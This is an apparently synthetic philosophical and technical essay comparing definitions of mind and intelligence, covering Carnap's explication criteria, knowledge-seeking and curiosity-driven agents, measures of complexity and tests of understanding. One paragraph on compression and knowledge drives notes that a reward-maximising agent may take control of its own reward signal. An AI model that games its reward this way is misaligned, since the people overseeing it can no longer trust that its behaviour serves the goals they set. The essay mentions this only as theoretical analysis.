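# Defining a mind as a system that seeks to understand other complex systems, and other definitions of intelligence

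## What is being defined, and what makes a definition good?

One proposed definition of a mind is a system that seeks to understand other complex systems. The wording has no known author, but the idea is common. Understanding-based definitions, such as this one, identify a mind or intelligence by understanding or the search for it. The main alternatives are goal-based definitions, which use success at achieving goals instead. The best known of these is universal intelligence, a mathematical measure from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Others define intelligence as the ability to steer outcomes or as the ability to learn efficiently.

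None of these definitions mentions human beings. An IQ test is enough for comparing schoolchildren. But an IQ score gives a person's standing within a population, with the average set at 100, and it means little for machines that may differ from one another by orders of magnitude. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a concept that would cover humans, dogs, flies, robots and programs with no body. They argue that separate tests for separate groups work well enough for children and adults, but not for things with quite different senses, speeds and surroundings. Some intelligence tests involve remembering digits and doing sums, which are trivial for a computer. Conversely, a test built around sight may underrate rats, which learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses.

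The list of candidates has since grown. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) places single cells, brains, AI systems and hybrids of living tissue and machinery in one framework. One of its cases is a slime mould, an organism without neurons that connects the food sites in a maze by close to the shortest routes. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Ball (2026) argues that people can't understand even their own minds until they stop treating the human mind as the standard for all others.

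People are also prone to two opposite mistakes about unfamiliar systems, which *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) calls "artificial mind blindness" and "artificial mind projection". The first is denying that a system has any psychology because it is not biological, and the second is inferring a human-like inner life from fluent talk. Settling on a definition beforehand gives some protection against both. A shared definition is also needed for making comparisons. Chen (2026) complains in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that everyone who compares AI systems with each other, or with people, now uses their own standard.

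### Mind and intelligence

The word "mind" describes what kind of thing something is, while intelligence is usually a matter of degree. One chess player may be more intelligent than another, but hardly anyone would say that she is more of a mind. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who wrote of "kinds and degrees" of intelligence in people, animals and machines.

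The division is not exact, since some researchers think that mind also comes in degrees. Solé and colleagues describe a dispute about this. One side holds that a bacterium swimming towards food and a person reasoning differ only in degree and organisation. The other holds that cognition requires particular equipment, such as a nervous system or the ability to manipulate symbols, and that a looser definition would cover anything that responds to anything. The philosopher Aaron Sloman accepted neither view in 1984. He thought that the space of possible minds has many breaks, so it is not a smooth continuum, and that no single line separates things with minds from things without them.

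"Mind" is also used to mean the capacity to feel, a sense that has little to do with intelligence. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, defines a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. A program that solved every problem but felt nothing would not qualify. Another survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), lists intelligence as one of eight capacities of mind, alongside emotions, self-awareness and free will. The proposed definition concerns what a mind does and doesn't mention experience, so it doesn't cover this sense of the word.

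The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a closer competitor in *The Universe of Minds* (2014), which defines a mind as "an instantiated intelligence with a knowledgebase about its environment". He reached this definition by asking what humans, other animals and artificial agents share, and he refers readers to Legg's work for the meaning of "intelligence". "Instantiated" means that something has to run a program, in a physical or simulated body, before there is a mind, since a program written on paper is only a string of symbols. The knowledge base also helps distinguish one mind from another, so two copies of one design count as different minds once they know different things, much as identical twins do. Yampolskiy considers only minds that can actively interact with their surroundings, which sets aside the question of whether rocks think. His definition requires a mind to have knowledge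 of its environment, while the proposed definition requires it to seek understanding, however much or little it already knows.

### Three tasks for a definition

To judge which of these definitions is better, we need to know what a definition is for. Some definitions report how people use a word. A dictionary entry for "mind" is wrong if English speakers do not use the word that way. Other definitions assign a meaning by stipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) offers the invented word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody can object that raimexes are not really rational, because the word had no earlier meaning, so the definition can only be judged by whether it is useful.

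The remaining task is to replace a vague concept already in use with a more exact one for some purpose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap named this explication, and called the old concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. An example from mathematics is the ordered pair, two things taken in a definite order. Set theory defines the pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This definition preserves the one fact about ordered pairs that mathematicians rely on, namely that ⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ exactly when x = u and y = v. Because it does, they accept its odd consequences, such as x being a member of a member of the pair, which nobody had in mind beforehand.

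What counts as an objection to the proposed definition of a mind depends on what the definition is meant to do. Imagine a creature that everyone agrees has a mind, but that doesn't seek to understand anything. If the definition reports how people use the word, this creature refutes it. If the definition is an explication, the creature is a drawback to weigh against whatever the new concept makes possible, since no single definition would be uniquely correct. If the definition is a stipulation, the creature could not refute it, but the definition would also tell us nothing about minds as people had thought of them before.

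The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to explication in 1963, arguing that to replace a puzzling concept is "to change the subject" and leave the original problem where it was. Carnap replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, that in many cases the original problem arose from the vagueness of ordinary language and had no solution in its old form. That reply will not satisfy someone who wants to know about minds in the ordinary sense. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, takes the more moderate view that whether the subject has changed depends on the purpose at hand. For example, some biological definitions of "berry" exclude strawberries and include bananas, which makes them useless for cooking but is not a fault in botany.

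### Carnap's four criteria

If explications are neither true nor false, we need another way to rank them, and Carnap gave four criteria. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most of the same cases. Chen's example of a definition that fails this test is intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres, which could do well on the other criteria but has nothing to do with what people mean by the word. The new concept should also be exact, with explicit rules for its use. Two people who disagree about whether a room is warm can agree that it is at 19 degrees once they have the concept of temperature.

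Fruitfulness is the capacity of a concept to figure in many general laws. The everyday word "fish" once included whales, but zoologists found a narrower concept more fruitful. Carnap called it piscis, and Brun simplifies its definition to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". Simplicity comes last, and Carnap used it mainly to choose between candidates that were about equally good in other respects. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is simple because it rests on the one-line rule that a mineral is harder than another if it scratches the other and leaves a visible mark.

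All four criteria are matters of degree, and they can conflict. In the whale example, the definition gained fruitfulness but lost some similarity. The AI researcher Pei Wang applies the criteria to his own field in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He writes that a good working definition stays close to common usage, draws a sharp boundary, leads to fruitful research and is as simple as possible. He thinks the final choice comes down to something like a weighted sum, with weights that researchers set subjectively. Two people could therefore accept all of Carnap's criteria and still prefer different definitions.

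The criteria rule out some definitions. Wang takes similarity to mean that a definition of intelligence must apply to an average human being, allow for the possibility of animal or alien intelligence, and exclude a program for sorting lists, which most people do not regard as intelligent. To be exact, a definition can use "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" only if the author defines those words first. Combining a definition based on "mind" with Yampolskiy's, which explains mind by intelligence, would be circular. Definitions based on understanding must likewise say what understanding is. Chen criticizes the Cambridge Dictionary for explaining intelligence as the ability to "understand and learn well", arguing that scientists have no settled definition of understanding either.

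### What existing definitions have in common

To judge whether a definition is similar to the old concept, we need to know something about the old concept. For intelligence, the fullest evidence is the collection that Legg and Hutter published in June 2007. It contains 70-odd definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some emphasize understanding, such as "the ability to learn, understand, and think about things" in Longman's dictionary, and R. W. Young's faculty by which "order is perceived in a situation previously considered disordered". Others emphasize goals, such as Ben Goertzel's "achieving complex goals in complex environments" and Ray Kurzweil's ability to use limited resources optimally "to achieve goals".

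The split follows the type of source. Twelve of the 18 dictionary and group definitions contain some form of "understand" or "comprehend". None of the 18 definitions from AI researchers does, and half of them use the word "goal" or "goals". The psychologists mostly use neither set of words and write about learning, judgement and adapting to new situations. A rough word count is weak evidence about concepts, but it suggests that understanding-based definitions are closer to the general reader's notion of intelligence, and goal-based definitions are closer to the one used in AI research.

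Legg and Hutter saw more agreement than division among definitions of intelligence. They found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Understanding does not appear in the definition because they regard it as implicit, as one of the capacities that enable an agent to succeed.

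The extent of this consensus is open to doubt, because in the longer paper Legg and Hutter derive the same features from ten psychologists' definitions that they had chosen for sharing a similar perspective, and then argue that the remaining definitions are compatible. They also distinguish the definition of intelligence from any test of it, whereas the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure.

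### Agent, environment, policy, goal and model

Nearly every exact definition of intelligence uses the terms in that sentence. A hotel shower can illustrate them. The guest who wants to wash is the agent, a system that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is everything the agent interacts with: the taps, pipes, boiler, and other guests drawing hot water. The observations are the temperatures the guest feels on one hand, and the actions are turns of the tap.

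The goal is water at a comfortable temperature. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent with no goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. Because nobody can explain a goal in words to a dog or to most machines, Legg and Hutter have the environment send the agent a reward, a number that measures how good its current situation is.

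A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of observations and actions. The whole history matters because a guest who feels cold water should wait if they have only just turned the tap towards hot, but turn it further if a minute has gone by. A simple policy is to turn towards hot whenever the water feels cold and towards cold whenever it feels hot. In a building with long pipes, a guest who follows this policy will get water that alternates between too cold and too hot.

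Another guest works out that the water takes ten seconds to arrive from the boiler, and waits. This guest has a model, a structure inside the system that represents the parts of something and how they are related. Models are central to some accounts of intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's tentative view that intelligence starts with a model of oneself and one's environment that yields predictions, and also includes the ability to affect the world and to carry lessons from one situation to another.

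A third guest might have learned by rote to turn the tap a little and count to ten, with no idea why. In most hotels this guest would get comfortable as quickly as the one with the model. Under a goal-based definition, the two differ only if their results do, perhaps in a hotel with unusual plumbing. They already differ under an understanding-based definition, because only one of them has tried to find out how the shower works.

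## What do "seeks", "other" and "complex" require of a mind?

Under the proposed definition, a mind is a system that *seeks* to understand other complex systems, so it must try to understand them but need not succeed. The hotel guest who waits ten seconds for the hot water tried to find out how the shower works and succeeded, but a guest who experimented with the tap all morning without working it out would also qualify.

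### The drive and the ability

"Seeks" refers to a drive to understand, which is different from the ability to understand. A toddler who keeps turning the tap has the drive but little of the ability. Ability without drive is a harder case for the definition. A retired heating engineer might be able to explain any boiler in the country but not have been curious about anything for years, so she answers questions only from what she already knows. Nearly everyone would say that she has a mind, but the definition would exclude her because she doesn't seek to understand anything.

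Sleeping people and newborns are also hard cases, both for definitions based on understanding and for those based on goals. Lewis, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, proposed in an article that a system must have goals to be intelligent, and a reader asked whether a newborn or a sleeping person would count. Lewis answered that a newborn has no conscious goals, but that its crying and sucking make sense as the behaviour of something with the goal of staying alive. Lewis had no answer for the sleeping person and later disowned the article. The answer about newborns doesn't help the proposed definition of a mind, because crying for milk is not an attempt to understand anything.

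A defender can reply that "seeks" describes a disposition, as "speaks French" does. A sleeping woman speaks French because she would speak it if someone woke her and asked her something in French. In the same sense, she seeks to understand things while asleep because she would try to understand them if she were awake. The reply also works for newborns if their looking around is already a kind of investigation. If it isn't, the defender has to say that babies will acquire the disposition later, which is a much weaker condition that a fertilised egg also meets.

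The reply works for the engineer if she would investigate a noise she couldn't explain in her own boiler. She would then have the disposition to seek understanding and have merely lacked an occasion to use it. If nothing would make her investigate, the defender must either deny that she has a mind or accept that the ability to understand is enough. Accepting ability would remove seeking from the definition and leave only understanding.

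Dispositions also need a limit, or everything will have them. A pocket calculator would seek to understand its surroundings if someone replaced its chip with a capable enough one. The sensible limit is to count only what a system would do as it is built, in conditions it could ordinarily meet.

### Measuring the drive

The disposition remains vague until somebody specifies what the system is disposed to increase. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau offered one answer in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), which presents a new model of intelligence: an agent with no teacher or reward, whose only goal is to explore its world completely in the best possible way. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter extended the idea to worlds that contain chance in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). Their agent is universal because its hypotheses can cover every computable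 environment, including random ones.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out how such agents work. The agent has a list of hypotheses about its environment. Each hypothesis ν gives a probability ν(e) to every possible observation e, and the agent gives each hypothesis a weight w(ν), which is its degree of belief that ν is true. Its overall prediction is the weighted average

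ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e).

After observing e, the agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each by ν(e)/ξ(e), so hypotheses that predicted the observation better than average gain weight. The agent's uncertainty is the entropy of its weights, −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν), which is zero when the agent is sure of one hypothesis and one bit when it is evenly divided between two. The information gain from an observation is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it, and the agent follows the policy with the highest expected total gain. An agent that maximises reward can have the same design, except that it adds up rewards instead of information gains.

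For example, suppose a coin is, with equal probability, either fair or certain to land heads. The agent starts with one bit of uncertainty. The first toss has a 1/4 chance of landing tails, which would prove the coin is fair, a gain of one bit. It has a 3/4 chance of landing heads, which would raise the probability that the coin always lands heads from 1/2 to 2/3. That would leave 0.918 bits of uncertainty, a gain of only 0.082 bits. The expected information gain is therefore 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.082, or 0.311 bits.

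Surprise differs from information gain. The surprise of an observation is −log₂ ξ(e), which is high whenever the agent thought the observation unlikely, for whatever reason. A coin known to be fair gives one bit of surprise on every toss but no information gain, because the agent has no hypothesis left to test.

| Coin | Expected surprise per toss | Expected information gain per toss |
|---|---|---|
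| Fair or always heads, at even odds | 0.811 bits | 0.311 bits |
| Known to be fair | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Known always to land heads | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Of the 0.811 bits for the doubtful coin, 0.311 come from the agent's ignorance about which coin it has. The other 0.5 come from the coin's own randomness, since there is an even chance that it is fair, and a fair coin yields one bit per toss.

An agent that seeks surprise does not distinguish ignorance from randomness, so it prefers the coin it knows to be fair. It will keep tossing that coin forever, because the thousandth toss is exactly as surprising as the first. An agent that seeks information gain picks the doubtful coin and loses interest at the first tails. If the coin keeps landing heads, the expected gain from another toss falls to about 0.005 bits after ten heads in a row, and by then almost anything else is more worth observing.

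Orseau's 2011 agent had this fault. Orseau conceded in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), that it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". The fault would do no harm in a world without chance, where ignorance would be the only source of surprise. Orseau and colleagues proved that their later agent does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it never takes.

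Aslanides and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in small simulated mazes. An agent could sense only which of the four neighbouring squares were walls, and one square held a dispenser that gave a reward with probability 3/4. In one version, the agents knew the layout and lacked only the dispenser's location, so once they had found it they had nothing left to learn. The surprise-seekers stayed beside it because its rewards were the only unpredictable thing in the maze, while the information-seeker wandered at random. In another version, the agents didn't know the layout, and the information-seeker explored much more than the others. In one run it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440.

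The random wandering is an odd result for the proposed definition, since a system that had understood everything would no longer seek anything. The appeal to dispositions doesn't solve this, because once the agent is certain of one hypothesis, the others have a weight of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise a weight from zero. Even if somebody rebuilt the maze around the agent, its curiosity wouldn't return. Real learners rarely reach certainty, but the example shows that a drive depends on what the system can doubt. *AIXIjs* (2017), a longer treatment of the same experiments, notes that knowledge is an objective quantity only relative to the choice of hypotheses and starting weights.

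An agent that maximises reward may do best by taking control of the reward signal, like the laboratory rats that could stimulate the reward circuits of their own brains. Orseau argued that a drive for knowledge is preferable because an agent can't cheat in this way to satisfy it. The agent can't plant new knowledge in its environment for itself to find, because it already knows whatever it would plant. This argument depends on measuring knowledge properly, since the agent in front of the detuned television is deluding itself in much the same way.

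### Compression progress

Orseau's agents are idealized and have unlimited time to compute. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes a drive for systems with limited computing power. Such a system stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Each time it finds one, it receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. Newton's law of gravity is an example of such compression, because one short formula shortens the record of many falling objects.

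Schmidhuber's system rates data as more interesting the faster its encoding of that data improves. Data from a camera in a dark room compresses almost to nothing, so the system soon has no more progress to make and rates the data as boring. It rates a screen of white noise as boring too, because that data never compresses and so allows no progress either.

Schmidhuber had made and corrected the detuned-television mistake two decades before Orseau. In 1990 he described curious programs that were rewarded for prediction errors, because he assumed that a predictor improves wherever it is often wrong. By 1991 he had seen that noise produces errors forever, so he rewarded improvements in the predictor instead. A version from 1995 measured how much each observation changed the predictor's probabilities, which is close to what the later knowledge-seeking agents maximise.

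Unlike information gain, compression progress doesn't require new observations. The digits of π look random to simple statistical tests, but a very short program generates all of them. A system that had stored a million digits and then found this program could replace nearly the whole record with it. A system limited to simple statistics could make no such progress, so π would interest it no more than white noise. The drive therefore depends partly on the ability. The engineer had the ability without the drive, but a system that could never improve its encoding would have no progress to seek.

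Schmidhuber also explains why a designer would build curiosity in. Better predictions help any system with goals, so a sufficiently capable one would discover by itself that investigating is useful. But this discovery takes computing time, and having the drive from the start saves time when rewards are rare. The proposed definition leaves open whether a mind must seek understanding for its own sake. The shower guest, for example, investigated in order to get warm. If investigating as a means to something else counts, a great many goal-directed agents will qualify, and the gap between understanding-based and goal-based definitions narrows. If it doesn't count, a practical person who looks into things only when she needs to would have no mind. That is hard to accept, so the broader reading is better.

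Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call telling noise from learnable structure an open problem in practice, because most existing methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or a huge amount of data to filter out the noise. Their method uses one neural network to predict the next observation and a second to estimate how wrong the first would have been before its latest update. It rewards the agent for the first network's improvement. They tested it on a simulated car that has to explore a valley, and added an action that freezes the car and shows random readings. When this action was available, the share of possible states that their agent visited fell from 76.5% to 67.0%. For an agent with a reward based on prediction error, it fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. Although their agent resisted the noise, several rival methods explored more when there was none.

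Hou and colleagues took the idea from a 2021 neuroscience study, which found that people monitor their own learning progress as they explore. If the finding is right, something like compression progress fairly describes the human drive and is not just an engineer's substitute for it.

"Seeks" can therefore be defined as precisely as Carnap would have wanted, but the condition is easy to meet. The simplest of the maze programs had a hundred hypotheses, one for each square where the dispenser might be, and its only aim was to find out which was true. Anyone who doubts that this program was a mind would have to exclude it using another word in the definition.

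### "Other"

The maze program could easily distinguish itself from the maze. The usual framework of agent and environment places the process that chooses the agent's actions outside the environment, and the word "other" makes the same separation. In the interview with MIRI, Orseau objected that no real system is separate from its environment in this way. A program runs on a computer that is part of the world, and other things can alter it. The usual framework lets an agent predict that a falling anvil will crush its body, because the body counts as part of the environment, but the framework fails when something interferes with the process that makes the predictions.

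Read literally, "other" means that trying to understand oneself does not count toward being a mind. A woman who spends the evening trying to understand her own temper is still a mind if she also tries to understand her sister, since a mind need only seek to understand *some* other systems. The word "other" therefore excludes only a being that studies nothing but itself.

The word "other" is a poor way to exclude machines that merely monitor themselves, such as a hard disk that checks its own surface for errors, although that might be one reason to keep it. If an engineer connected the same checking program to a second disk, the program would be examining another system but would be no more like a mind than before.

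Self-knowledge may also be hard to avoid for anything that seriously tries to understand the rest of the world. Schmidhuber points out that one thing is involved in all of an agent's actions and observations, which is the agent. A system that wants a short record of its history will therefore do well to create an internal symbol for itself. (He adds that a system using this symbol could be called conscious, a much larger claim that the argument about short records doesn't support.)

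Mathematics raises a different difficulty, because a mathematician working on prime numbers receives no observations from them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics as an example of a paradox in information theory. On the standard measures, working out the consequences of something cannot add significant information to it, yet mathematicians get new knowledge from axioms alone. The paper also cites AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, with the rules of each game and no human examples. The rules and the learning method are short, so on the standard measures the program learned next to nothing, although it went on to play better than any human.

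The ideal knowledge-seeking agent has the same limitation. Its hypotheses already include all their consequences, so a proof would give it no information gain, and it would have no reason to do mathematics. Schmidhuber's drive, by contrast, applies to both pure mathematicians and infants, because a limited system can discover that something it already has is simpler than it looked. Since every real mathematician has limited computing power, a measure that allows for this limit is the better account of "seeks".

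It is less clear whether the prime numbers are a *system*. They have parts and relations, which is enough for someone to model them. But *Measuring complexity* (Wiesner and Ladyman, 2019) holds that complex systems are always dynamic, and the primes never change. A being devoted entirely to mathematics would count as a mind only if "system" means anything with parts and relations, and "other" means little more than "something".

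### "Complex"

Kolmogorov complexity, the best-known measure of complexity, does not suit this definition of a mind because it ranks random noise highest. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million ones in a row have a very low complexity because a short loop can print them. The results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list them. If "complex" meant this, a mind would be a system that seeks to understand noise, in which there is nothing to understand, and the agent in front of the detuned television would be an ideal example of a mind.

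Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, illustrate the alternative with a cup of coffee. Just after someone pours in the cream, the cup is easy to describe as a layer of cream on a layer of coffee. It is easy to describe again once the two have fully mixed. In between, the cream forms swirls and tendrils that take much longer to describe. Disorder rises throughout, but complexity in the ordinary sense rises and then falls. A good measure of complexity should be low for both simple and random things, and high only for things that are neither.

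They simulated the cup as a grid of coffee and cream particles and measured what they call apparent complexity. They blurred the picture to remove accidental detail, then used the size of a compressed file to estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of what remained. The measure rose to a peak and then fell when the particles interacted, but it never became large when they moved independently. The method's weakness, as they admit, is that somebody has to choose how to blur the picture. If the filter is chosen to suit human eyes, the result may depend more on human vision than on the coffee.

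Other measures avoid that choice, but they give low values to some intricate patterns. Sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program for a set in which the object is a typical member. A random string is typical of the set of all strings of its length, a set that is easy to describe, so its sophistication is low. But Aaronson and colleagues show that sophistication is also low for nearly everything that a short random process produces, including their swirling coffee. Logical depth is the time that the shortest program takes to run. It is low for simple and random strings, as it should be, because fast programs produce both. But it is also low for some intricate patterns, because their programs are short and fast too.

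A measure of complexity has to do more than give low scores to both perfect order and total randomness. Multiplying disorder by one minus disorder does that, giving zero for both and higher scores in between. *Comment on "Simple Measure of Complexity"* objects that any such formula gives the same score to every arrangement with the same amount of disorder, however different their structures are. Structure is the important part for the proposed definition, because it is what there is to understand.

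The measure that Finzi and colleagues propose, epiplexity, comes closest to this. It begins by fixing how long an observer may compute. Among all the programs P that run within the limit and assign probabilities to the data X, it selects the one that minimises

length of P + expected value of log₂ 1/P(X).

The length of the winning program is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that the observer can extract. The remaining term measures what still looks random to that observer. A repeating pattern scores low on both. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and a lot of randomness. The same is true of numbers from a good pseudorandom generator. Their Kolmogorov complexity is low because a short program produces them, but no observer with a realistic time limit can find that program.

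Complexity then depends on the observer, so a more powerful intellect may find fewer complex systems around it. An unlimited one might find hardly any, and so fail to count as a mind under this definition. In the Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid turn on and off by a few fixed rules, and shapes appear that travel across the grid and collide in regular ways. An observer with limited time has to learn about these shapes to predict anything, while an unlimited observer can simply run the rules. A defender could set the standard of complexity by what is complex for human beings, but then the definition would depend on the human case, which it was meant to avoid.

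Wiesner and Ladyman describe complexity with a list of conditions and products rather than a single number. The conditions are many elements, many interactions, disorder, feedback and openness to the surroundings. The products include self-organisation, memory and adaptive behaviour. A complex system meets every condition and shows at least one of the products. A beehive qualifies, but a honeycomb is only a piece of order that a complex system has produced. This list doesn't depend on the observer's computing power, and it gives a reason to exclude the maze program, because a fixed maze with one dispenser has no feedback or self-organisation. It would also exclude a scientist who cared only about honeycombs, or only about single hydrogen atoms, which seems wrong because whether she is a mind surely depends on something about her, not on how many parts her subject has.

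### A mind in a simple world

The same doubt arises about a being whose whole world is simple. Suppose it lives in an empty room where a lamp goes on and off once a minute. After an hour there is nothing more to find out. If a mind must actually be engaged with complex systems, this being has no mind, but then a prisoner in a bare cell would start to lose her mind once she was locked in. The appeal to dispositions avoids this problem, because the prisoner would investigate a richer world if she were in one, and the being in the room might too. On this reading, "complex" describes what a mind is equipped to investigate, whether or not anything complex is nearby.

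It would still be surprising to find such equipment in a creature whose ancestors had always lived in that room. In *Naturalism and teleology*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2012) argues that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity. If so, cognition would have no function in a simple world, and we would not expect it to evolve there. Bacteria provide some evidence for this. Lyon's *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* reports that bacteria in more complex surroundings have more of the proteins that cells use to detect and pass on signals, although the number of these proteins does not always reflect how complex the bacteria's behaviour is.

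That evidence is about where minds are likely to arise. It doesn't settle whether a being that already has the equipment stops being a mind when its world is dull. Such a being would itself be a complex system, quite possibly the only one in the room. If it tried to understand itself, it would be trying to understand a complex system, and only the word "other" in the definition would keep it from counting as a mind.

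## What is understanding, and how could a system show it?

The proposed definition of a mind is circular if only a mind can understand something. For example, if understanding means having a thing clear in one's mind, then a mind is a system that seeks to have things clear in its mind. That doesn't help us decide whether an octopus or a computer program is a mind. The definition needs an account of understanding that we can apply to a system before we know whether it has a mind.

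In *About Understanding*, Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues (2016) complain that AI researchers rarely try to explain what understanding is. The field mostly uses the word in labels such as "scene understanding" and "language understanding", for programs that break pictures or sentences into parts. Thórisson and colleagues call their own theory pragmatic because it concerns the understanding that helps an agent act.

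### Models of a phenomenon

In this theory, a phenomenon is any process or state of affairs. It consists of elements and the relations between them, such as one thing causing another or being part of it. For the tides in a harbour, the elements include the water, the seabed, the Moon, the Sun and the turning Earth, and the relations include the Moon's pull on the water. Other relations connect the tides to things outside them, such as ships that run aground and mussels that feed at high water.

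An agent understands a phenomenon through models of it, which are information structures the agent can use to predict, explain, re-create or make plans about the phenomenon. Understanding comes in degrees, which depend on how complete the models are (how many of the phenomenon's elements they represent) and how accurate they are. For example, a fisherman may know exactly how the tide affects boats and mussels but not what causes it, while a physicist may know only the cause.

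Nothing here mentions a mind, but the word "model" could still assume one. A textbook on the tides contains a more complete and accurate account than most people could give, but it understands nothing. The theory can exclude the textbook because an agent has to be able to use its models, and a book doesn't use its own contents. "Use" can mean simply that the model affects what the system predicts and does, so that altering the model would alter the system's behaviour. We can check this for a ship's autopilot without deciding whether the autopilot has a mind. If using a model meant reading and understanding it, the definition would be circular again.

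The theory is not always stated so carefully. *Evaluating Understanding* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2017) says that it "rests on the notion of minds, or agents, making models". If the theory required minds, it could not be used to define them, but it requires only agents, and a system can be an agent without having a mind. *About Understanding* also claims that a computer's answer to a square-root problem has no meaning without a "biological being" to interpret it. This is an odd claim from researchers who want to build machines that understand, but it is part of their account of meaning, and their definition of understanding does not depend on it.

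*Do Machines Understand?* (Thórisson and Kremelberg, 2017) describes understanding as a process of creating and checking models. The paper compares two hypothetical systems that are identical except that only one can improve its own knowledge, and suggests that the other may not understand anything. By that standard, a carpenter who lost the ability to form new memories would no longer understand carpentry, even if he worked as well as before. Treating understanding as a process would also make "seeks to understand" partly redundant, because understanding would already include the seeking. The proposed definition works better if understanding is the state of having good models.

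### Four kinds of evidence

Since a system's models are internal, a tester usually needs outward signs of them. Thórisson and colleagues list four, from weakest to strongest: predicting the phenomenon, achieving goals with respect to it, explaining it, and re-creating it.

Prediction is the weakest evidence of understanding because it can rest on correlations alone. In many harbours, high water comes about 50 minutes later each day, and anyone who has noticed this can predict tomorrow's tide without thinking of the Moon. Nineteenth-century engineers built machines that drew a harbour's tides for a year ahead by adding together regular waves that people had fitted to past measurements there.

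Bieger and Thórisson explain how to make prediction tests more thorough. The tester gives the values of some variables at certain times and asks about other variables at both earlier and later times. Their example is an electronic circuit that adds three binary digits, with delays built in. Anyone who understands the circuit can easily work out the output from the inputs, but several different inputs may give the same output, so working backwards may not yield a single answer. For the tides, a tester could give the height of the water at noon and ask where the Moon was. Bieger and Thórisson recommend many small tests over one large one, because the tester could not tell from a wrong answer about the whole circuit which part the system had misunderstood.

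Achieving goals is stronger evidence because it can require knowing what would happen if something changed. Suppose an engineer wants to build a barrier across the mouth of a bay. The old measurements describe the bay without a barrier, so the brass machine's predictions would no longer apply. A model of how water flows through the bay could still work, because the engineer could add the barrier to it. Thórisson and colleagues would accept an effective plan as evidence, even if the agent couldn't build the barrier itself. In the circuit, a typical task is to switch on one output before a deadline while keeping another part off, with control of only two of the three inputs. The system has to plan backwards through the delays and respond to changes in the third input.

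Many goals can be achieved with little understanding. A captain who wants to cross a sandbar can look up the time of high water in a printed table. Thórisson and colleagues concede that agents sometimes reach goals through "hacks", so they rank explanation above achieving goals. Someone explaining the tides should be able to say why there are usually two high tides a day rather than one. The Moon pulls the near side of the Earth more strongly than the centre, and the centre more strongly than the far side, so the water bulges on both sides.

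Explanation's high rank is doubtful, because people can memorize explanations. A pupil can recite the one about the two bulges without being able to work anything out from it, and so can an AI system trained on textbooks. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) avoids this problem by asking AI agents to explain worlds with invented laws of physics. In one of these worlds, an agent correctly found that gravity weakened in proportion to distance, not to its square. But it missed a uniform northward push and identified all 26 particles as sources of gravity when only one was. Its explanation scored 0.40 out of 1. In the terms of the pragmatic theory, the explanation was incomplete because it left out the push, and inaccurate because it included false sources of gravity.

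Re-creating a phenomenon is the strongest evidence of understanding it. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote on his blackboard that he didn't understand what he couldn't create. Bieger and Thórisson use re-creation to mean producing a model that leaves no aspect of the phenomenon unexplained. They don't require a physical copy, since then no one could understand a planet. A model of the tides could be a simulation that starts with the Moon, the Sun, the Earth and the shape of the coast, and produces the right water heights. Someone explaining the tides can leave out friction with the seabed, but a simulation that omits it may get the heights wrong.

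Thórisson and colleagues want all four tests because omitting any of them risks finding understanding where there is none, or missing it where it exists. Thórisson and Kremelberg note that somebody can complete a task by following instructions without understanding it, as in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. Failing a test doesn't prove a lack of understanding either. Most cyclists can't explain how they stay upright, and a system with an excellent model of a circuit may fail a test because it is bad at reasoning backwards. Combining the tests helps because a shortcut that works on one may fail on another. The brass machine predicts but can't plan the barrier, and the pupil who recites can't build the simulation.

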